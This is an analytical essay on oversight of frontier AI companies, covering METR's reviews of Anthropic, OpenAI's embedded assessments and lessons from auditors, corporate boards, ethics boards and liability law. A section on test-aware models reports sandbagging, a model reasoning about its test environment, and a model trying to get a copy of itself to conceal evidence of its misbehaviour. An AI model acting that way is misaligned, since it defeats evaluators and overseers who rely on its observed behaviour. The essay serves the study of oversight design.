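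Anthropic's reviews show how much private information can matter. METR read a confidential version of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. The public wording, though not false, left out the uncertainty that someone judging a threshold would most want to know about.

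METR also spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for research of this kind. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where it had relied on redacted evidence. Outsiders know what METR concluded and how much evidence is missing, but they mostly have to trust its judgement.

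### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work with the company's internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because many risks depend on how developers use and control models internally, which outside testers can't see by sending requests to a finished model.

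The four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, safety tests and internal use among the areas they will examine.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its priorities within the access that OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.
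- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is spending six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

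The assessors can see more than METR saw when it tested Sol. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to at least one internal-only model, raw reasoning, safety case documents, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. The assessors can also examine a model much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

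But OpenAI still decides what the assessors see. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI may refuse. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company has not pre-approved, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots: "They tell you what you’re missing." OpenAI answered that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

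These limits matter more than they seem to, because assessors can only request documents they know or suspect exist. The FAA's training officials could have asked Boeing about MCAS at low speeds, but nobody had told them there was anything to ask about. They might have found out from a chance conversation with a flight-test engineer.

The agreements do make refusals more visible. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce can report this publicly and explain how it affected the conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that OpenAI may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. These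 terms give a company that has nothing to hide a reason to share more, since a long list of refusals will make readers suspicious.

Transluce can examine internal-only models but cannot publish results about them, so the public will not see its findings on the models that outsiders know least about. OpenAI's board is better placed because its Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Directors who previously depended on management's account of a model will be able to compare it with Transluce's.

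The assessors still have no vote on a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots are shorter, though it plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Anthropic's public commitment goes somewhat further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company describes METR's access as "employee-like" and says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. The redactions show that giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily allow them to publish more.

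### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators with access to everything a company knows about a model could still misjudge it, because the company might be wrong too. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently then. An aircraft that performed well only during certification flights would pose the same problem.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would see, on average, one case of misbehaviour instead of ten. They would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with about 1 in 23,000 if the model could not recognise tests. More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal the misbehaviour, but evaluators would still underestimate its rate by a factor of ten.

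A model might also do badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to minimise this risk when they test a model, and to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in their results.

METR saw substantial evidence in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning that the model was thinking about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Testing a finished model from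 outside can't distinguish hidden misbehaviour from a real improvement.

Evaluators can hide their questions from a developer so that it cannot prepare a model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see. The questions and the model were both encrypted and sent to a secure part of Google's computers, so the institute could not see the model's weights either. However, the model still has to read the questions and may recognise them as a test.

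Records of ordinary work are harder for a model to game than tests, provided it doesn't realise that someone will check them. Apollo's pilot will therefore examine what OpenAI's models did during internal use as well as how they performed in tests. It will also assess whether evaluators could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers. This matters because that reasoning may show evaluators that the model has recognised a test.

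## Who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewer

A reviewer can depend on an applicant through appointment, payment, removal, or social and career ties, and a rule against one kind of dependence can leave the others in place. For example, a US president appoints federal judges but can't remove them. Members of a university's ethics board get no fee from the researchers they review, but they may work alongside them. Evaluators who catch an AI model hiding its misbehaviour still have to report it, and the company they report on may have chosen them, may be paying them and may decide whether to hire them again.

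Whoever appoints the reviewer can influence the outcome before the review starts. Some honest reviewers are stricter than others, so an applicant who can choose a lenient one doesn't need to pressure anyone. A reviewer who wants the next contract also has a reason to avoid quarrels with whoever pays. The power to remove a reviewer can influence reviews even if nobody uses it, and using it once gives the reviewer's colleagues a strong warning against objecting. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass, a specialist who had objected to some of Enron's bookkeeping, off its Enron work after Enron complained.

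Career ties affect decisions even in the patent office, where examiners are civil servants. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, so the examiners were probably protecting their job prospects rather than honouring private deals.

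### Biased reviewers who believe what they report

Auditors are supposed to serve investors, but *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) points out that the companies they audit hire, pay and sometimes fire them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the effect on auditors "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

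Auditors have to make ambiguous judgments, such as how much of the money owed to a client will be paid, more often than they face a choice between the truth and a bribe. People tend to accept a conclusion they like as long as the evidence allows it, and to demand stronger evidence for one they dislike. An auditor who accepts a slightly generous estimate one year will also find it awkward to object to a more generous one the next, because objecting would raise questions about the accounts she has already signed.

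*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which volunteers valued a company on behalf of an interested party. Their valuations leaned toward that party's interests, even when they gave a private judgement and had a clear incentive to be objective, so they apparently believed their own figures. If so, telling reviewers to be honest won't help much.

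Practising auditors seem to behave much like laboratory volunteers, even though they have professional reputations to protect. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 auditors from a large firm judged several ambiguous cases. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were on average 30 percent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

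The accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. Some evidence supported Nelson's side. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found no link between the consulting fees the companies paid their auditors and the auditors' willingness to warn that the companies might fail. But clients had chosen and paid every auditor in the sample, so the study could only compare more dependent auditors with less dependent ones. It could not show what auditors would do if clients had no say in their appointment or pay.

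### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, did make that comparison. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution control board. Each factory used to choose its own auditor, pay it directly and could replace it the next year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and had people on the research team. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

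Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Auditors received a fixed fee, which came from a central pool and was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did, according to Duflo and colleagues. So the auditors caught at most 12 percent of the plants over the limit (7 ÷ 59). Their readings clustered just below the limit. Careless auditors would have made mistakes in both directions, so many of these figures must have been invented. Gujarat is therefore better evidence that dependence leads reviewers to report results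 they know are wrong than that it biases them unconsciously.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, averaged across pollutants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of this size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors, without changing the pollution limits.

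The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused the improvement. Random assignment ended the plant's power to appoint and remove its auditor, payment from a central pool ended its power over the auditor's pay, and repeat measurements made lying riskier. These three changes began together, and nobody tested them separately. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so it can't explain the first year's improvement. If the repeat measurements alone were enough, an AI company could go on choosing its own evaluators as long as someone repeated their tests, but if random assignment mattered most, repeating the tests would achieve much less.

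Two features of Gujarat's pollution audits would be hard to copy at an AI release gate. Engineers could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit, but evaluators who disagree about whether a model might deceive its developers have no comparable measurement. Plants also had a reason to care about an honest report because the pollution board could close them, whereas an honest report on an AI model may reach only the executives who want to release it.

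In a companion study, the same researchers found that some auditors reported accurately under the old system, even when plants chose and paid them. These auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. The reason may be that plants with trusted auditors had less trouble with the regulator. Reputation may keep some reviewers honest, but it had not been enough to make audits reliable across the market. In 2015 the pollution board began assigning auditors at random.

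### Boards that the chief executive helped to choose

A chief executive often has a say in who joins the company's board. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of an American company's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. As that share rose, the board became less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, and the chief executive's pay went up without becoming more closely tied to performance.

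Many of these directors were independent under stock exchange rules, which roughly means they had no job or significant business with the company. Coles and colleagues found that independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved as though they were not independent. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better guide to how closely a board supervised management than the total share of independent directors.

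These data are observational. A chief executive who has done well tends to stay for years, during which most directors will be replaced anyway, and a board may then have good reason to be patient. The rise in pay is harder to explain this way, because pay did not become more closely tied to performance.

*Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studies stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had previously covered, which gives unusually direct evidence of what directors thought before they were appointed. Of these analysts' recommendations, 82 percent had been to buy the shares, compared with 57 percent for other analysts. They also had relatively poor forecasting records, which weakens the defence that companies were picking the people who understood them best. Analysts seldom become directors, so the study covers only a small share of directors. Still, all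 of the directors it covers could pass a test of independence that looks only at jobs and money.

A friendly board may have the advantage of being told more. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who wants the board's advice but, like the applicant in Aghion and Tirole's model, shares less information with reviewers who are likely to interfere. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board.

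Suppose managers reveal 40 percent of serious flaws to an independent board and 80 percent to a friendly one. If the independent board acts on 90 percent of the flaws it learns about, it stops 36 percent of all serious flaws. If the friendly board acts on only half of the flaws it learns about, it stops 40 percent. But if managers had to reveal 80 percent of serious flaws to either board, the independent board would stop 72 percent and the friendly board would still stop only 40 percent.

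The case for friendly reviewers therefore depends on managers being able to withhold information. It is stronger for a board that meets six times a year than for a reviewer who can read the test results directly. Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting advice and supervision between two boards, as in some European countries, so that a chief executive can confide in the advisers without helping the supervisors.

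### Ethics boards that charge for reviews

Researchers can often choose between their own institution's IRB and an independent one that charges for its reviews. Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott (2006) debated these commercial boards in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* Lemmens and Elliott objected that a commercial board depends on clients who can take their business elsewhere. Emanuel answered that a university's board has conflicts of interest too, since the university wants the grant money and prestige, and that nobody had shown that commercial boards do worse.

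Each side is right about a different kind of dependence. A commercial reviewer in another state is unlikely to know the researcher but needs the fee, while a university reviewer doesn't need the fee but may one day need the researcher's vote on a promotion. The commercial board that approved the GAO's fictitious gel shows that such boards can fail badly, but one test isn't enough to show which kind of board is better.

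The question has become more pressing because commercial boards, also called independent boards, now review much more research. The GAO's 2023 report on IRBs found that they reviewed about a quarter of research on new drugs in 2012 and nearly half in 2021. Private equity firms have bought into the largest of them. Independent boards say they keep sales staff apart from reviewers. This protects reviewers from angry clients, but they still know where the board's income comes from. The GAO could not determine whether any of this had made reviews worse, because there is no agreed way to measure how well IRBs protect people. It recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services bring interested parties together to work on such a measure.

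Letting applicants choose their board can do harm even if every board is unbiased. Suppose each board independently refuses an unsound study 80 percent of the time. An applicant limited to one board will get an unsound study approved 20 percent of the time, but one who can try up to five boards, moving on after each refusal, will get it approved 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration considered making applicants tell an IRB about any earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it concluded that IRB shopping was not a big enough problem to justify a rule. That may be true, but shopping is hard to count when nobody has to disclose a refusal. The initial choice of board now matters more, because federal rules have since required most federally funded studies at several American sites to rely on a single IRB. There is often no second board at another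 hospital to notice what the first one missed.

### Who chooses the reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies choose most of their own reviewers, but the terms differ a good deal.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove | Social and career ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI, as employer | Leadership, at the latest when a one-year term ends | Members are leaders within OpenAI |
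| Anthropic's RSO | Not specified in the policy | Anthropic, as employer | Not specified in the policy | A member of Anthropic's staff |
| External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval | Not specified in the policy | Not specified in the policy | No close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic |
| METR | The company that invites it | Donors, though companies provide free use of their models | The company, by ending access | Friends at AI companies, and an office building shared with some of their staff |
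| Apollo Research | The client | Usually the client, at market rates | The client, by not renewing | Staff with a financial interest in the client stay out of the evaluation |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the applicant in all four ways. Leadership appoints its chair and members. OpenAI says that one-year terms bring in fresh perspectives and that leadership can reappoint people for continuity. But leadership can also drop a difficult member without giving a reason, by letting a term run out. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so replacing the chair could be enough to change its recommendations.

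The SAG's members know the models well, some may have taken the job because the risks worry them, and none of this shows that they are timid. But their position is close to that of Gujarat's auditors before the reform, with the added problem that the people who appoint them also manage their careers. Leadership can also reorganise the staff who gather the evidence. Constantin describes it as disputed whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, but nobody has suggested that OpenAI would have needed the SAG's consent to do so.

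Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also an employee, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or removes the officer. In October 2024 the company gave the role to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is harder to sideline than a junior manager, but usually has far more money in the company. Staff can bypass the officer by raising a suspected breach of the policy with at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer or, if the complaint concerns the officer, with a member of the board.

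Anthropic's rules for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports are much stricter. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the people who do the review or anyone above them in the organisation. These people also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

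The rules don't mention some ties that mattered elsewhere, such as close friends, former colleagues or a reviewer's hope of a job at Anthropic. A rule about hoped-for jobs would have covered the patent examiners. The rules also say reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". Read literally, that could allow a firm that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers. Anthropic also draws up the list of candidates, though the trust can turn a candidate down.

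The trust is fairly independent of the company's executives. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and chose their own successors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That threat is remote compared with a one-year term, but the shareholders who could carry it out lose money when a release is late.

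METR has gone furthest in avoiding company money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading developers. But it does use a significant amount of free access to their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

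Gyges is right about removal. METR would lose no fees if Anthropic shut it out, but an evaluator needs access at least as much as it needs money. The social ties are a weaker objection in practice, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and disclosed how much of its evidence the company had redacted, when it could easily have said less. But readers can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make.

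Apollo Research works more like an accounting firm. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, and that it refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also turns down other grants and investments from companies it evaluates. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result can still worry about the next contract, as an accountant with a fixed fee does.

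Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude with clients. This gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to look safe, much as consulting work gave accounting firms a reason to keep their audit clients happy. The partnership isn't a shareholding, though, and Accenture is large enough to survive without the business.

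### OpenAI's safety committee and its main board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stands above management, so the chief executive doesn't formally appoint its members. Its independence depends partly on its members' other roles. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly all the directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, also sat on the company's board. They included three of the committee's four members. The fourth, committee chair Zico Kolter, could attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

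A director who sits on both boards may help approve a sales plan and then have to consider delaying the product it depends on. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety matters. The experiments on auditors give some reason to doubt that people can set an interest aside because a rule requires it. But directors on both boards hear about new products early, which is the advantage Adams and Ferreira describe. Kolter's arrangement may be better than either a seat on both boards or no access to the second, because an observer gets the information without having voted for the plan.

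In September 2026 the committee gained Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who is openly worried about losing control of AI. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He is also well connected in a small field, since METR, one of the assessors now working inside OpenAI, began as part of a research centre that he founded.

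Directors can lose their seats even when they have every formal protection. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors never publicly tied the dispute to a particular release, so this isn't a case of a blocked model, but anyone who joined the board later knew that most of those who dismissed Altman had left.

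### Outside auditors and internal audit

Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank supervisor works for the government. There is good evidence that the supervisor's employer matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how federal and state supervisors rated the same bank under the same rules, which was possible because they take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no sign that hopes of jobs at the banks made them lenient.

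In the bank study, the two supervisors differed even though neither depended on the bank for an appointment. Preventing AI companies from choosing their reviewers would remove one source of leniency, but a government anxious to stay ahead of a rival country might still be lenient.

Developers have begun to support some outside control. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies promise to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, although a company that picks its partners keeps the power of appointment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes a little further and calls for stronger public institutions that would test models before release and support independent assessments. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are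 safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Both companies could try part of this without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the evaluators.

Assigning reviewers at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models. If only four were qualified and a developer could exclude two of them over conflicts of interest or trade secrets, it would still have a large say in who reviewed it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looked at audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account without much more attention to how audit systems are set up.

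Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes internal audit as a complementary check. Internal auditors are employees who examine whether a company's risk management works and report to the board, not only to executives. The company pays them, but under the profession's standards the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of the team. They also have access that outside evaluators lack, because they can talk to colleagues and know which documents exist.

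The telecoms company WorldCom shows why an internal reviewer needs to be able to report to the board. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began to examine suspicious entries in the accounts. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who supervised her day to day, asked her to delay the work. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and her team uncovered $3.8 billion in false entries that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. If she could have reported only to Sullivan, he might have been able to keep the false entries hidden.

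Anthropic's policy sets out the conflict rules and the trust's right of approval only in its section on reviewing Risk Reports. It does not bar executives from choosing the outside firm that checks each year whether they followed procedure.

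## What liability does to reviewers

Reviewers who depend on an applicant have a reason to approve. Making them legally liable for approvals that turn out badly can give them a reason to refuse, but the effect depends on what the law punishes.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a proposal is unsound with probability p. If she approves an unsound proposal, she loses L on average, in damages, fines or disgrace. If she refuses a sound one, her loss is K, which covers the applicant's anger and the work of writing down her reasons. She does better to approve when pL is less than (1 − p)K, or equivalently when p is below K/(K + L).

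If she faces no penalty for a bad approval, L is zero, so the cut-off is 1 and she approves everything. She also has no reason to read the file, because nothing in it could change her decision. If L equals K, she approves anything more likely to be sound than unsound. If L is 99 times K, she refuses anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being unsound. That threshold might suit a risky drug trial, but it would be far too strict for a questionnaire about sleeping habits. Punishing reviewers for bad outcomes therefore works well only if L and K are roughly in proportion to the harm and the benefit at stake.

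A law might instead punish a reviewer only for skipping procedure, such as holding a meeting without minutes. The penalty is then the same for sound and unsound proposals, so p no longer affects her decision. She completes the file if doing so is less of a burden than the penalty she expects, and then she approves.

### Directors who almost never pay

Outside directors, those who aren't also managers, bear almost no financial cost. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director of an American public company personally paid damages or legal fees. No public record shows who pays, so they searched court decisions and press reports and interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers and brokers.

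The study found 13 cases, ten of which involved failures of oversight. Shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Even if all 13 were among them, they would be only 0.4 percent of the total.

Directors rarely pay out of their own pockets because companies promise to cover their legal costs and damages, and buy insurance for what they can't cover. Shareholders' lawyers also usually prefer a settlement paid by the company or insurer over a long trial for a director's savings. The directors who did pay for poor oversight mostly served insolvent companies with too little insurance. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million between them, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million and then another $1.5 million. In both cases the lead plaintiff insisted on personal payments.

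The one case that led to a payment after trial involved something very like a rubber stamp. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that they had not informed themselves adequately. The case settled for $23.5 million, more than twice what the insurance covered. According to the public account, the buyer's owners paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness.

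In a companion article, Black and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern, in which markets and politics restore near-zero personal liability whenever something threatens it. Their *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* reports much the same result in other countries, even though their laws differ greatly.

These counts are two decades old and cover only money. Directors also lose time and reputation in a lawsuit, so L isn't quite zero. Many directors greatly overestimated the financial risk, and a reviewer's behaviour depends on the risk she perceives. Black and colleagues warn that too much fear would drive away qualified directors and make the rest overcautious, but they did not measure whether directors who felt safer approved worse proposals.

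### What Delaware requires of a board

Delaware's duty of oversight comes closer to making directors liable for missing procedure. It dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for bringing such problems to its attention. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make directors liable. He called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

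In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty either by never setting up a reporting system or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its reports. Both count as bad faith, so the 1986 law doesn't excuse directors for either.

For years judges dismissed most of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. The ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results that apparently never reached the directors. Blue Bell answered that it followed food safety regulations and that managers often briefed the board on operations. The court held that neither amounted to an effort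 by the board itself to monitor the company's most important risk, and let the case proceed.

Delaware judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors didn't discuss it regularly, and that after the first 737 MAX crash they treated it largely as a public relations problem. Zurn refused to dismiss the claim. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

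To be reasonably safe from such a claim, a board needs someone responsible for the company's central risks, regular discussion of those risks, a procedure that requires managers to report bad news, and minutes showing that all this happened. Minutes matter because shareholders can demand a company's records before they sue. If safety never appears in the records, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it.

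Courts seldom ask whether the board decided well. Judges usually know less about the business than directors do, and they learn of a decision only after it has gone wrong, when a reasonable gamble can look foolish. Directors who expected judges to second-guess them might refuse risks worth taking. Allen wrote in the Caremark case that directors are not liable even for a decision a judge considers stupid or egregious, if they reached it through a rational process or in good faith.

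A board that hears every safety report and then approves a dangerous product is in a much better legal position than one that never asked for the reports. The duty to collect information still has some value, because it makes directors less likely to be as poorly informed as the officials who certified the 737 MAX, but it does little about directors who have the information and misjudge it.

### Why ethics boards err toward caution

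IRBs face the opposite imbalance. In 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal regulators briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. The same year, patients in a cancer vaccine trial in Tulsa, Oklahoma, sued members of the review board that had approved it. No regulator has comparable reason to suspend a university whose board turned down a study that would have saved lives, and the people who might have benefited don't know who they are.

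In the model's terms, L is large and K is small, so we would expect boards to ask for more than the risk justifies. For a 2012 study, Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 IRB leaders, administrators and members from 34 institutions. They said federal audits and guidance strongly influenced their work, and that they were stuck between the agencies and frustrated researchers. Because the study relies on interviews, it is better evidence of what they worry about than of how those worries change their decisions.

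A board worried about liability can often protect itself more easily by adding a paragraph to the consent form than by finding out whether a study is dangerous. If the form lists every conceivable risk, participants can hardly complain that they weren't warned. The extra text takes the board little effort, but patients have to read it. Albala, Doyle and Appelbaum (2010) examined consent forms at one institution over 25 years and found that they grew by about a page and a half per decade. Fear of lawsuits probably explains only part of that growth, because trials also became more complicated and regulators required more disclosures.

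Delay works in a similar way. A board member with a vague doubt can ask for another round of clarifications without taking responsibility for a refusal or an approval. The delay mostly harms the researcher and any patients waiting for the result.

A death may bring in inspectors, but much of what they can examine is procedure. At Johns Hopkins, regulators objected, among other things, that the board had not discussed most studies individually at its meetings and had kept inadequate minutes. Those were real failings, and fixing them may well have improved the reviews. But a board that wants to pass its next inspection will learn to keep good minutes first, because it can be sure of doing that, while catching the next dangerous study is much harder.

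### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have studied accountability, a milder form of liability in which people expect to have to justify their judgements to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

How accountability affects people's judgement depends on what they know about their audience and when they learn that they must answer to it. Those who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt its opinion because that is easier than forming their own. Those who have already committed themselves look for arguments to defend what they did. People tend to criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. Lerner and Tetlock concluded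 that it also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a judgement than about the judgement itself.

Few workplaces meet all these conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with working staff from several advertising agencies. Making them accountable sometimes even led them to stress the information the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

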